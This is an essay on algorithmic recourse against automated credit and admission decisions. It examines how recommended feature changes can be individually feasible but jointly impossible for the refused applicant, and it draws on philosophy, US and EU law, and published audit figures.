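# Recourse against automated decisions and the burden on the individual: when the recommended changes cannot all be made

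## What recourse is and what it promises

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to turn an automated system's refusal into an acceptance by changing things about themselves that the system takes into account. In lending, the usual example, a bank refuses a loan because its credit model rates the applicant as too risky. The bank might also tell the applicant that reducing their debt from $3,250 to $1,000 will make their next application succeed. An applicant who pays off the difference, reapplies and gets the loan has used recourse. The same idea applies to hiring, insurance, university admission and public services, wherever software accepts or refuses people.

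Computer scientists took up the idea fairly recently. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, which state how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, moved from explaining the decision to changing it, and gave the problem a mathematical form on which later work builds. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argued that recourse is a basic good for anyone who lives under the decisions of algorithms and bureaucracies. They also listed many ways in which the computer scientists' version falls short of that good.

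### The cheapest change that works

A credit model processes an application as a list of features, such as income, debt or the number of credit cards. Ustun and colleagues give the example of an applicant with five cards, $3,250 of debt, no savings account and no retirement account. The applicant could gain approval by cutting the cards to three, cutting the debt to $1,000, or opening both accounts. Each of these three options is a flipset, a set of feature changes that would reverse the decision.

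To find such a set by computer, write x for the person's features and f for the model, which returns +1 for a favourable decision and −1 for an unfavourable one. An action a is a list of changes, one per feature, with a zero wherever the person leaves a feature alone. The action set A(x) holds all the combinations of changes that this person is able to make. Every action also has a cost, a number that stands for the effort it demands. For someone with f(x) = −1, the recourse problem is:

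minimise cost(a; x) over all a in A(x), subject to f(x + a) = +1

In words, look through everything the person could do, keep whatever would reverse the decision, and recommend the cheapest of what remains.

Some applicants have no recourse. Suppose a model approves only applicants who tick all of ten boxes, and one box records something nobody can change, such as place of birth. Anyone who can't tick that box will be rejected, whatever they do about the other nine. Ustun and colleagues give a general version of this case and show that such a model can be as accurate as any model could be. A lender can therefore build an excellent model honestly and still leave some applicants without recourse.

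The answer is only as good as the action set A(x) and the cost function, both of which the system's designers supply. To define the action set, they have to decide which features a person can act on. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes features people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of other actions, such as a credit score that moves when someone pays debts on time, and those that never change, such as a birthplace. The survey also separates what a person can do from what is plausible, which means how closely the changed profile resembles profiles found in the data. In its example, the United States refuses a Middle Eastern doctoral student a visa for a conference. The data may well contain students in the same field, with the same record, who were born elsewhere and got their visas.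 A profile with a different birthplace is therefore plausible, but it doesn't help the student, who cannot change where they were born.

The cost function is even less restricted. Ustun and colleagues require only that making no change has zero cost and that a larger change never has a lower cost than a smaller one. Their ready-made functions measure changes in percentiles of the population the model will be applied to, reasoning that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile in school grades is harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

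Venkatasubramanian and Alfano have a small example that shows how much rides on this number. A university admits applicants by a rule with two features, a score on the SAT admission test and a high-school grade average:

0.5 × (test score / 1500) + 0.5 × (grade average / 3) ≥ 1

A student with a test score of 1200 and a grade average of 3.0 gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the university turns them down. Either of two simple flipsets would bring the total to 1. The student could retake the test and score 1500, or raise the average to 3.6. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano assign a cost of 300 units to the retake and 600 to the better grades, so the advice is to retake the test.

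The 600 is an arithmetical slip, but it shows how the advice depends on the assumed difficulty of each change. They assume that a tenth of a grade point is as hard to gain as 10 points on the test, which makes a whole grade point worth 100 units of effort. Raising the average by 0.6 then takes 60 units, and the student should work only on their grades. The figure would be 600 if a tenth of a grade point were as hard to gain as 100 test points. Once a grade point is worth more than 500 units, the advice is to work on the test instead, even though the student, the university and the admission rule are the same. A student who receives the recommendation cannot see the assumed rate or say that it is wrong for them.

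The expression x + a also assumes that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, reject this assumption. They treat each change as an intervention, which in causal modelling means setting one variable and letting the effects carry through to the others. Take an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and a lender who approves when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. If only one feature changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in this position save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two changes together are exactly enough. Knock-on effects can also work against a person. A farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill for a better yield also moves it somewhere colder, and may gain nothing.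 Accounting for these effects requires a causal model of the person's circumstances, which, as the survey notes, nobody can recover from observational data alone.

### Recourse and appeal

A lender may refuse someone because they have defaulted on several loans, or because their file wrongly lists them as a defaulter when they repaid on time and in full. The first person has to improve their finances before a lender will accept them, while the second needs somebody to correct the file. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call correcting the file "appeal" and use "recourse narrowly conceived" for changing one's circumstances. They value both, and think that a person stuck in an error-ridden system without appeal is at least as badly off as one in an error-free system with no intelligible way to get a better decision.

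The formula does not distinguish between the two cases. If the file shows $2,000 of debt that the applicant has already repaid, the computer still returns "reduce your debt by $2,000". Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore want the letter to set out the changed profile, with a contact for appeals for anyone who already fits it and a deadline for everyone else to make the changes. An appeal takes time and persistence, sometimes a lot of both, but it does not require people to rearrange their lives, so objections to the burdens of recourse do not automatically apply to appeals.

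### Why planning needs a way back

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano begin their case for recourse with long-range plans, in which each step depends on the one before. Someone who wants to spend next year's holiday in Hawaii might need to take a course, earn a certificate, get a second job, save money, and then buy a plane ticket. Starting the course is sensible only if they trust that each step will lead to the next.

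An automated refusal breaks such a chain. A person wants a loan to buy a car, to drive to a better-paid job, to look after a family. When the lender refuses, they also lose everything that depended on the loan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a 2007 study from New Jersey, where the state often suspended driving licences for reasons unrelated to safe driving. Of the people who lost their licence, 42 per cent reported losing their job, and 45 per cent of those could not find another. To resume planning after such a loss, a person has to know of some way to get a better decision. Without one, they can hope for what they wanted but cannot plan for it.

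Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat recourse as what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good, one that delivers some benefit across a range of situations, including ones that never arise. A friend, for example, favours you today and would still favour you if your luck turned. Similarly, a person with recourse can get bad decisions reversed, whichever ones come, so one successful reversal is not enough. The benefit begins before any refusal, because recourse gives people peace of mind and a reason to trust the system enough to plan around it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also offer an argument based on human dignity, for readers who prefer that to one based on good consequences. On Kantian accounts, dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own ends and direct one's own life, and both require the kind of planning that recourse protects.

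It is hard to dispute that people need some dependable way to recover from a bad decision, but whether recovery should depend on changes to the person is a separate question. Someone can also plan with confidence if the admission rule is lenient, if a different lender applies a different rule, or if an official can make an exception. The planning argument supports all of these equally well, so it does not by itself show that the person refused should do the work. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano themselves want relatives and appointed representatives to be able to do some of it.

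### Information, an attainable action, a remedy to rely on

Writers have used the term "recourse" for at least three different promises, and much of the disagreement about recourse comes from switching between them.

The weakest promise is to give true information about what would have changed the decision. In the survey by Karimi and colleagues, this information answers the question "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" A university that tells a rejected student "1500 would have got you in" has kept this promise, even if the student could never score 1500.

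A stronger promise is to identify an action that this particular person can take. The survey's matching question is what the applicant could have done to develop the winning profile. Technical researchers often settle this by labelling a feature as actionable for people in general. Ustun and colleagues, for instance, treat opening a savings account as actionable in their sample letter, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano ask whether an undocumented immigrant could open one. If not, the lender has given that applicant correct information that they cannot act on.

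The strongest promise is a remedy that people can rely on whenever a decision goes against them. The person must be able to act on the advice, and the decision-maker must honour it when they come back. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who learns the grade average required for a computer science major, retakes classes for a year to reach it, and then finds that the department has raised the requirement. The original definition by Ustun and colleagues promises less. It concerns a fixed model, so it protects the applicant only while the lender keeps using that model.

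Recourse can promise a person information, an attainable action, or a remedy they can rely on, and each promise includes the ones before it. Planning and trust require the last and strongest promise, but the standard formula, even with a well-drawn action set, yields at most an action that would work today. Anyone who cites the value of planning to support a list of feature changes should explain how a list that would work today gives a person a remedy they can rely on.

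### What refused people receive in practice

Legal duties to explain a refusal do not require full information about what to change. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a creditor who refuses an applicant to give the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. The official commentary of the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, says that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The instructions for the sample forms, as reproduced in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, an unofficial mirror of US regulations, let a creditor write "length of residence" instead of the clearer "too short a period of residence". An applicant can therefore learn which factor hurt them without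 learning whether it was too high or too low, or what value to aim for.

Under the Federal Reserve Board's (2011) rules on adverse action notices, a lender that refuses an applicant based on a credit report must generally also disclose the score it used, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). The lender must also tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors in the report. That right gives the applicant a way to appeal, but none of the other information sets a target for the applicant to reach. Ustun and colleagues proposed adding flipsets to the notices to fill this gap.

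European law comes closer, though it still does not require advice. In the leading case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, even though the information Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer suggested very good credit standing. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) gives a person in this position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step is enough. For such credit profiling, the Court added, a national court "could" find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

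That is in effect a counterfactual explanation, but the Court treated it as one acceptable way of explaining a decision and did not make it compulsory. The Court also did not require that the person be able to bring about the different data. The court-appointed expert in the Austrian case listed date of birth and sex among the data for the firm to disclose, and a statement that a younger applicant would have passed might well count as a clear explanation. The Court held that the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can express their point of view and contest the decision, which is closer to appeal than to recourse. In 2026 the Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing still presented the ruling as current law in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

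The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) has since added a separate right. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. The article does not require the organisation to say what the person should change.

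In late 2026, it is unclear whether the right in Article 86 can be used yet. July's amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed much of the regime for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, and according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whatever was not postponed applies from 2 August 2026, so the right formally exists. But it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. One can read the article as already usable, because Annex III names the relevant uses, or as having no effect until the classification rules start to apply. The amending regulation does not settle which reading is correct.

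So the stronger promises come from researchers and designers of recourse software, and the legal duties described above do not oblige lenders to keep them. Few applicants can yet have been harmed by a legally required flipset, because these laws require none. But the proposal to put flipsets in refusal letters is serious enough that its consequences are worth working out before lenders adopt it.

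### The argument against the promise

The most worrying consequence concerns applicants who get correct advice that they cannot follow. Laid out step by step, the argument is this:

1. The two stronger promises, an action this person can take and a remedy they can rely on, require an attainable action: at least one set of changes that would reverse the decision and that the person can actually carry out.
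2. Changes that a person could make one at a time may not be jointly attainable, as when a letter asks someone to finish a degree, spend less and pay off debt faster, all in the same year.
3. The people whom automated systems refuse most often have the least time, money and social connections with which to act, and those who start from worse circumstances may also have further to go, as Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, found in simulations.
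4. The advice nevertheless makes the outcome look like their responsibility, since a person who knows what to do and has not done it seems to have only themselves to blame.
5. Therefore, for many of the people who most need recourse, the advice keeps at best the promise of information, and it leaves them with a burden that they cannot discharge.

The stronger promises require an attainable action almost by definition. How often possible changes clash, and how few resources refused applicants have to act with, are empirical questions, and the strength of the argument depends on the answers. If the advice fails one applicant in a thousand, the software needs repair, but if it fails one in three, the whole promise is in doubt. If the claim about responsibility also holds, advice that nobody can follow can do harm rather than being merely useless. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raised a version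 of each of these worries in their paper and still concluded that recourse is worth having, so accepting the premises does not by itself commit anyone to giving it up.

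## Changes that are possible one at a time but not together

Most recourse software assumes that a person who can change either of two features can change both, though its designers rarely say so. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reject this assumption, using the example of education, spending and debt. Someone could quit their job and take out student loans to complete a master's degree, which would improve their education but damage their finances. They could instead work overtime and pay down debt, but neglect their education.

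They write that acting on all three at once "may prove challenging or even impossible", but they don't estimate how often this is the case. Some people can make all three changes. For example, an employer who pays for a part-time degree removes most of the conflict. But a designer who has checked each change separately still doesn't know whether a given person can make them together.

### Being able to do each and being able to do both

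Philosophers have a standard way of showing why the inference fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, updated 2025) describes a "modal" analysis, on which a person can do something if they do it in at least one possible situation that meets some fixed condition, such as that the past and the laws of nature stay as they are. In one such situation, the person in the example spends this year on the degree, and in another they spend it on overtime, but there may be no situation in which they do both. If ◇ stands for "it is possible that", then ◇X and ◇Y can both be true while ◇(X and Y) is false.

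Not everyone accepts the modal analysis, but the older conditional analysis gives the same result. On that analysis, a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. This person would finish the degree if they tried, and would work the overtime if they tried, but if they tried to do both, they would fail at one.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, which also requires standing at the line with a racquet and a ball. A designer who labels education "actionable" is describing something like a general ability, but an applicant needs the specific one, which takes free evenings and money for the fees. An applicant who signs up for overtime is as capable of studying as before but no longer has the evenings free.

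### Whether obligations add up

Obligations raise a similar puzzle. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, describes Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at a distant gym, both at 7pm. She ought to keep each promise but can't keep both.

This leads to a contradiction if one accepts two principles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out. The first is that "ought" implies "can". The second, the agglomeration principle, is that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The second principle implies that Mary ought to go to both meetings. But she can't, so the first implies that it is false that she ought to.

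In 1965, the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. His reason was that people in Mary's position think they ought to do each thing but don't think they ought to do both. Others have rejected "ought implies can", or have said that Mary doesn't have two binding obligations, only an obligation to keep one promise or the other. Beirlaen thinks Williams went too far, because if the airport meeting were at 10pm, Mary plainly ought to go to both. Beirlaen would therefore let obligations combine only where the person can meet them together.

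Recourse software could adopt the same rule and combine two changes only when the applicant can make both. Without this rule, the applicant is in one way worse off than Mary. If she keeps one promise, at least one friend has company, but an applicant who makes two of three necessary changes may benefit from having less debt and still gets the same refusal as one who makes none. Williams's solution, in which each obligation holds separately, doesn't help someone whose changes count only if they make all of them, and neither does choosing one change or another.

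If "ought" implies "can", an applicant who cannot carry out the whole flipset has no obligation to do so, however much they want the loan. Someone who rejects that principle still has a reason to object to the advice, because the lender offers the flipset as a way to get the loan, and it isn't one if the applicant can't carry it out.

### The error in the action set

Write A₁(x) for all the changes a person could make to the first feature if they attended to nothing else, A₂(x) for the second, and so on up to the last feature, d. A method that checks features separately searches every combination of these ranges:

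B(x) = A₁(x) × A₂(x) × … × A_d(x)

The person's real action set, A(x), may be a small part of B(x). The mistake is to recommend a combination from B(x) as if it were in A(x).

This mistake makes recourse look more common than it is, because a successful search may find a combination that lies outside A(x). Ustun and colleagues treat a failed search as proof that the person has no recourse. That is still correct if B(x) contains everything in A(x), since nothing in the smaller set can work if nothing in the larger one does. But B(x) can leave out some combinations in A(x) when one change makes another possible, as when a training certificate qualifies someone for better-paid shifts.

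A designer can avoid this error by leaving impossible combinations out of A(x), and *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) gives a routine for testing whether any permitted action leads to a suggested profile. But someone has to supply the joint limits, and recent methods often have none. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) warn that a person may not be able to make changes together that they could make individually. Yet their formula for what a person can do only lists a range for each feature. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (August 2026) also limits features one at a time, holding some fixed and letting others move in only one direction.

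Checking for plausibility catches some impossible combinations. If no accepted applicant in the data has a certain profile, a method that favours familiar profiles will tend to avoid it. But many accepted applicants have a degree, modest spending and little debt. Some of them took ten years to achieve all three, or had parents who paid their university fees, so their profiles don't show that a particular refused applicant can do the same by next spring.

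Marilyn Frye's essay *Oppression* (1983) illustrates this mistake with a birdcage. Someone who inspects the cage one wire at a time will never see why the bird doesn't fly around the wire, because only the arrangement of the wires keeps it in. Frye was writing about the oppression of women and objected to applying the word "oppression" to every frustration, so two conflicting recommendations in a refusal letter don't make a cage in Frye's sense. But they do show how a designer can approve every feature individually and still approve a combination of changes that nobody in the applicant's position could make.

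### Four sources of conflict

Some changes exclude each other by definition. A file may have one yes-or-no entry for "married" and another for "single", and software that treats the entries as independent could recommend changing both to yes, which no amount of effort or money would make possible. This kind of conflict is the easiest to fix, because a designer can find it by reading the list of entries and rule it out for everybody at once.

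A second kind of conflict arises when making one change causes the opposite of another. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give the example of medical advice to raise one's weight and lower one's body mass index. The index is weight divided by the square of height, so an adult 1.75 metres tall who goes from 70 to 77 kilograms moves from about 22.9 to 25.1. A growing teenager could make both changes, since the conflict depends on height staying the same. Similarly, in Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's student loan example, if borrowing is the only way to pay for the degree, getting the degree raises the debt.

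Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that when features are connected, the software should measure distance along a curved surface made up of the combinations that can occur together, rather than in a straight line through all combinations. They admit that learning the surface is the harder part, because the modeller has to know how the features interact. Data about many people can help, since weight affects body mass index in much the same way for all adults.

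Such data help much less with the third source of conflict, which arises when two changes require the same hours or money. Neither the definition of a degree nor the way loans work prevents people from studying and repaying debt in the same year, and some people do both. Whether a particular applicant can do both depends on their free time, spare money and other commitments. Lenders seldom record free time, and what the applicant can manage may change when a parent falls ill or their work shifts change.

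The fourth source of conflict is advice from separate decision-makers. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe an academic who applies for jobs at research universities and small liberal arts colleges, gets none, and asks the hiring committees what would have helped. The research universities recommend publishing more, in more prestigious journals. The colleges recommend that the candidate stop publishing and build a longer record of undergraduate teaching. The candidate could follow either recommendation, but not both.

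The academic can choose one route, because one job is enough. Philosophers who say that Mary ought to keep one promise or the other could simply say that the academic ought to pursue one route or the other. But the academic then loses the chance to keep both open in a bad market, which matters a good deal to someone who has just failed on both. It is worse for someone who needs two favourable decisions. Suppose a landlord wants to see more savings and a bank wants to see less debt, and the person has $250 a month to put towards one or the other. The landlord's software and the bank's each account completely and correctly for their own requirements but not for the other's, so neither can detect the conflict. All four conflicts arise within one person's life, and competition with other applicants for the same jobs or course places can add to them.

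### A worked example

A hypothetical loan applicant has 15 spare hours a week and $300 a month, and needs 11 more points to pass. The lender recommends three changes, one of which is to work extra shifts. Childcare would use up the pay from those shifts, but the higher income on the applicant's file would still earn points.

| Change | Hours a week | Money a month | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a certificate course | 10 | $200 | 4 |
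| Work extra shifts | 12 | $0 | 5 |
| Repay debt faster | 0 | $250 | 5 |
| All three together | 22 | $450 | 14 |

Each of the three changes is within the applicant's limits if it is the only one, so the applicant would truthfully say yes if a designer asked about each in turn. The three changes allow eight combinations, including making none, and a method that checks features separately treats all eight as available.

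The applicant can manage five of the eight combinations: no change, any one of the three changes, or the extra shifts with the debt repayment, which together take 12 hours a week and $250 a month. That pair earns 10 points, one short of the pass mark. The other two pairs also earn too few points, and the applicant could not manage either, since the certificate and the shifts would take 22 hours a week, and the certificate and the repayment would take $450 a month. Only all three changes together reach 11 points, so the software recommends them, but they require 7 hours a week and $150 a month more than the applicant has.

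A second applicant has the same file but has 25 hours a week and $600 a month to spare. This person can make all three changes and still have 3 hours and $150 left over. The lender sends both applicants the same letter, which is useful only to the second.

Adjusting the separate ranges won't describe the first applicant correctly, because any ranges that allow the certificate and the extra shifts individually also allow them together. A designer could mark the certificate as impossible and correctly conclude that this person has no recourse, but the certificate is possible. Part of the problem is the notation A(x), which suggests that the file x determines what a person can do, although these two applicants have the same x and different action sets. Budde and colleagues attach the feasible set to the person instead of the file, so their version can distinguish the two applicants, but it still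 can't express a limit that applies only to combinations.

If the pass mark in the example were one point lower, the shifts and the repayment would be enough, and the first applicant would have recourse. The problem also does not arise when a single change is enough. Many methods favour flipsets that alter few features, which makes clashes within a flipset less likely. People far enough below the threshold to need several changes at once are the most exposed.

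### Making the changes in sequence

One objection is that the applicant needn't make all the changes at the same time. Suppose each change takes six months. The applicant could take the certificate course in the first half of the year, then work the shifts and repay the debt in the second half. Neither stage goes over 15 hours or $300, and by the end of the year the applicant has all 14 points. Similarly, Mary can keep both promises if one meeting is at 7pm and the other at 10pm.

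The objection is a good one, and it means that a claim of joint infeasibility needs a time limit. A certificate stays on file once earned, and a repaid debt stays repaid, but higher income counts only while the shifts continue. If the applicant starts with the shifts and the repayment, they have to drop the shifts in order to study, and they reapply with 4 + 5 = 9 points, which is too few. The three changes succeed only if the applicant studies first, and the flipset doesn't give an order. If the lender keeps its offer open for only nine months, neither order works.

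Waiting is risky because the lender may change its rule, as the university department did while its student was retaking classes, or the applicant's circumstances may get worse. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses mainly for being close to retirement. The bank could truthfully say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that such advice treats a large debt as something a person can pay off at once. If the applicant pays off $10,000 a year, they will have reduced their debt by the recommended amount at 70, but their age will then count against them even more.

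### Finding another flipset

A designer might also reply that if the applicant can't make one set of changes, the software should look for another. The invented applicant is only one point short with the shifts and the repayment. If asking for a slightly smaller loan earns that point, they can pass without finding more hours or money, provided the smaller loan still pays for what they need.

Budde and colleagues have some evidence on how often such an alternative exists. They simulated loan applicants, modelled on a German credit dataset, who could change only their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They then limited each applicant to three, two or one of these features, chosen at random, and had a solver search for changes that would reverse the decision. The solver used the true causal equations and rejected implausible profiles.

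| Features each applicant could change | Share for whom the solver found recourse |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 79.6% |
| 2 | 53.9% |
| 1 | 22.0% |

When two features were left, about half the applicants had another route, so the objection has some merit but cannot be relied on.

Budde and colleagues' restriction only approximates joint infeasibility. They say it could represent people who can't act on every feature at once, but they model it by removing particular features altogether. Someone who can change any two of the four features, but never three, has six pairs to choose from and will have recourse at least as often as someone confined to one random pair, so 53.9 per cent is a low estimate for such people. The plausibility rule also lowered the share of people for whom the solver found recourse. A faster method that treated plausibility as a preference instead of a strict rule found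 changes that worked for 99.1 per cent of applicants who could change two features, but only 48.1 per cent of the resulting profiles were at least as likely in the data as the applicant's original one. An unusual profile may still be attainable for a particular person, so the true share with recourse could lie anywhere between the two methods' figures.

The average effort required is a poor guide to the problem because it leaves out people for whom no change works. When the number of features the solver could use fell from four to one, the average for successful changes rose only from 0.057 to 0.077 on the researchers' cost scale, while the share of applicants with any recourse fell by more than three quarters. A lender that tracked only this average would see a small increase in effort and miss the people left without recourse.

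Offering people several flipsets, as Ustun and colleagues allow, gives them a choice, but following one may rule out the others, as it did with the two kinds of advice to the academic. An applicant who spends their savings on a course and then fails it may no longer be able to afford the repayment plan that was the other option.

### Very hard and impossible

The hardest objection to answer is that the applicant could make all the changes if they had to. They are 7 hours a week short, which they could make up by sleeping an hour less each night. They are also $150 a month short, which they might save on food. People do live like that for years, and "15 spare hours" is partly a judgement about what someone should have to give up. Borrowing the $150 would not help, since it would undo much of the repayment.

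Part of the reply is that doing something once, by luck, is not the same as being able to do it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, whom the encyclopedia's entry on abilities discusses, points out that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. The applicant's year might work out if no child falls ill, no shift moves and nothing in the home breaks. A plan that depends on all of that is closer to a lucky throw than to an ability, and it falls far short of what Venkatasubramanian and Alfano meant by recourse, which is a dependable way to recover from a refusal.

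Some combinations of changes are possible but extremely onerous, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat these cases separately. Their example is a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only by having a somewhat risky operation. They propose an upper limit on the burden. If even the least onerous flipset exceeds it, the letter would describe the changes, explain that they are probably too onerous to pursue, and leave the decision to the applicant. This avoids both false encouragement and a false claim that nothing can be done.

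A limit on total cost can still allow changes that an applicant cannot make together, because it adds hours and money into a single sum. Suppose that the lender counts each weekly hour as equal to $20 a month. The three changes then cost 22 × 20 + 450 = $890. An applicant with 30 spare hours and $300 has 30 × 20 + 300 = $900, and so appears to have enough. But this applicant is $150 a month short, with 8 hours a week left over. Working those hours would not make up the difference, because childcare would use up the pay.

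## Whether software can find out what a person can do

A software designer could reply that joint infeasibility is only a modelling error. If a program recommends three changes that an applicant cannot make together, somebody left a limit out of the action set and should put it in. For the loan applicant with 15 spare hours a week and $300 a month, two lines would do it. Let c, s and r equal 1 if the applicant takes the certificate course, works the extra shifts or repays debt faster, and 0 otherwise. Then:

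10c + 12s ≤ 15

200c + 250r ≤ 300

With both lines in place, the search can no longer recommend all three changes, so the designer is right that software can express joint limits. It is less clear how a lender would learn the figures of 15 and 300, or how correct advice would help the applicant.

### Proving that no permitted change works

*Prediction without Preclusion*, by Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, lists the kinds of limits a designer can specify on how a person's features can change. Some limits concern a single feature. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Others link several features. A person can't be both married and single, and someone without a job works zero hours a week. Anyone who adds two years of account history also becomes two years older, which matters if the model counts age against them.

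From these rules the researchers build a reachable set, which contains every profile that a person could get to by permitted actions:

R(x) = {x + a : a in A(x)}

To build the set of profiles a person can reach, a solver finds the smallest permitted action, records the resulting profile, rules that action out and searches again, until it can prove that no actions remain. The auditor then runs the lender's model on every profile in the set. If the model accepts any of them, the person has recourse. If it rejects them all, the person has no recourse, provided the set is complete; if the set is incomplete, the auditor cannot tell. Kothari and colleagues call this procedure recourse verification. It rules out recourse only after every reachable profile has been checked, whereas an ordinary search may find nothing because it missed a profile the model would accept.

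They illustrate this with a model that has two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before, and whether they are at least 60. Neither can change from yes to no. In the invented data, 42 people have a yes for both, of whom 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid. The most accurate model refuses all 42. Each person's reachable set contains only their present profile, so the 15 who would have repaid can do nothing to change the refusal.

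The auditor can sometimes show, without running the model, that a person has recourse. Suppose an applicant could reach the profiles of 8 per cent of the people in the data who repaid. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 8 per cent of those who repaid must accept at least one of these profiles, so it gives the applicant recourse.

The method gives proofs only when each feature has a limited number of possible values. For features such as exact income, *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) shows how to sample the reachable profiles, which gives an estimate instead of a proof.

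Checking one file at a time also misses people who have not applied yet. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method that searches for ranges of profiles within which nobody has recourse. Its proofs rest on Farkas' lemma, the result that a list of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The method handles only linear models, but an outside auditor can use it without applicant files, given the model and a description of the people the model will be applied to.

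### How much false advice better modelling would fix

Kothari and colleagues audited models trained on three lending datasets: 5,842 people with home-equity credit lines, 1,000 German borrowers, and 120,268 people in data from a public competition, Give Me Some Credit. They limited changes only by rules that hold for everybody, such as those about age and marital status. Even so, every model they tried left some refused applicants without recourse. The share ranged from 0.2 to 31.3 per cent and depended heavily on the model. On the competition data, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) left 15.6 per cent of the people it refused without recourse, against 0.2 per cent for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees).

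The researchers then ran two existing recourse methods on the same models: the original one by Ustun and colleagues, and DiCE, a program that suggests several alternative profiles. Neither can enforce rules that tie features together. On the home-equity data, with the logistic regression, the original method gave impossible advice to 41.1 per cent of refused applicants and DiCE to 34.4 per cent. When the researchers specified only which features were fixed and which values were possible, but not which way each feature could move, the original method produced advice for 99.9 per cent of refused applicants, but for 95.5 per cent the advice broke the full set of rules.

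These figures also give the designer's reply some support. On the home-equity data, 77.8 per cent of refused applicants had a permitted way to reverse the decision. The original method, in its stricter version, gave advice to all of them and to another 8.1 per cent who had no recourse. So of the 41.1 per cent who got impossible advice, about 33 points were people for whom a complete search would have found something permitted. On the competition data, the original method gave impossible advice to 40.7 per cent, all of whom had a permitted alternative. Better modelling would have replaced most of this false advice with advice that obeyed the rules.

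The rules are generous about what people can change, though. They treat every applicant without a guarantor in the German data as able to find one, and everyone in the competition data as able to raise their monthly income. No rule limits the total time or money a person can spend on the changes. Kothari and colleagues recognise that people face further limits, and recommend using such an audit to flag harmful models but never to certify that a model is safe. Further limits can only reduce the profiles a person can reach, so the 22.2 per cent without recourse on the home-equity data is a minimum for that model.

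### Refusal letters that name the wrong features

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, turned the same machinery on the explanations that lenders already send. Many US lenders choose the reasons in a refusal letter with SHAP or LIME, two methods that score how much each feature contributed to the decision. A large contribution doesn't mean that changing the feature would help. Cheon and colleagues therefore define a responsiveness score for each feature:

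score of a feature = permitted changes to it that reverse the decision ÷ all permitted changes to it

One example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept this person with two loans or with none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3 because two of the three possible reductions work. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the person cannot change it.

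The scores consider one feature at a time, so the researchers also counted how many refused applicants needed more than one change. For the logistic regression models, the results were:

| Dataset | One change is enough | Two or more changes needed | No permitted change works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |

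The middle column roughly indicates how many people joint infeasibility could affect. The applicants in it have recourse only if they can combine changes, and nobody checked whether they had the time or money to do so. In the home-equity data, they are more than a third of those refused. The shares depend on the fitted model, however. For XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, Cheon and colleagues report that 53.1 per cent of refused home-equity applicants had no recourse, whereas Kothari and colleagues had reported 22.3 per cent on the same dataset.

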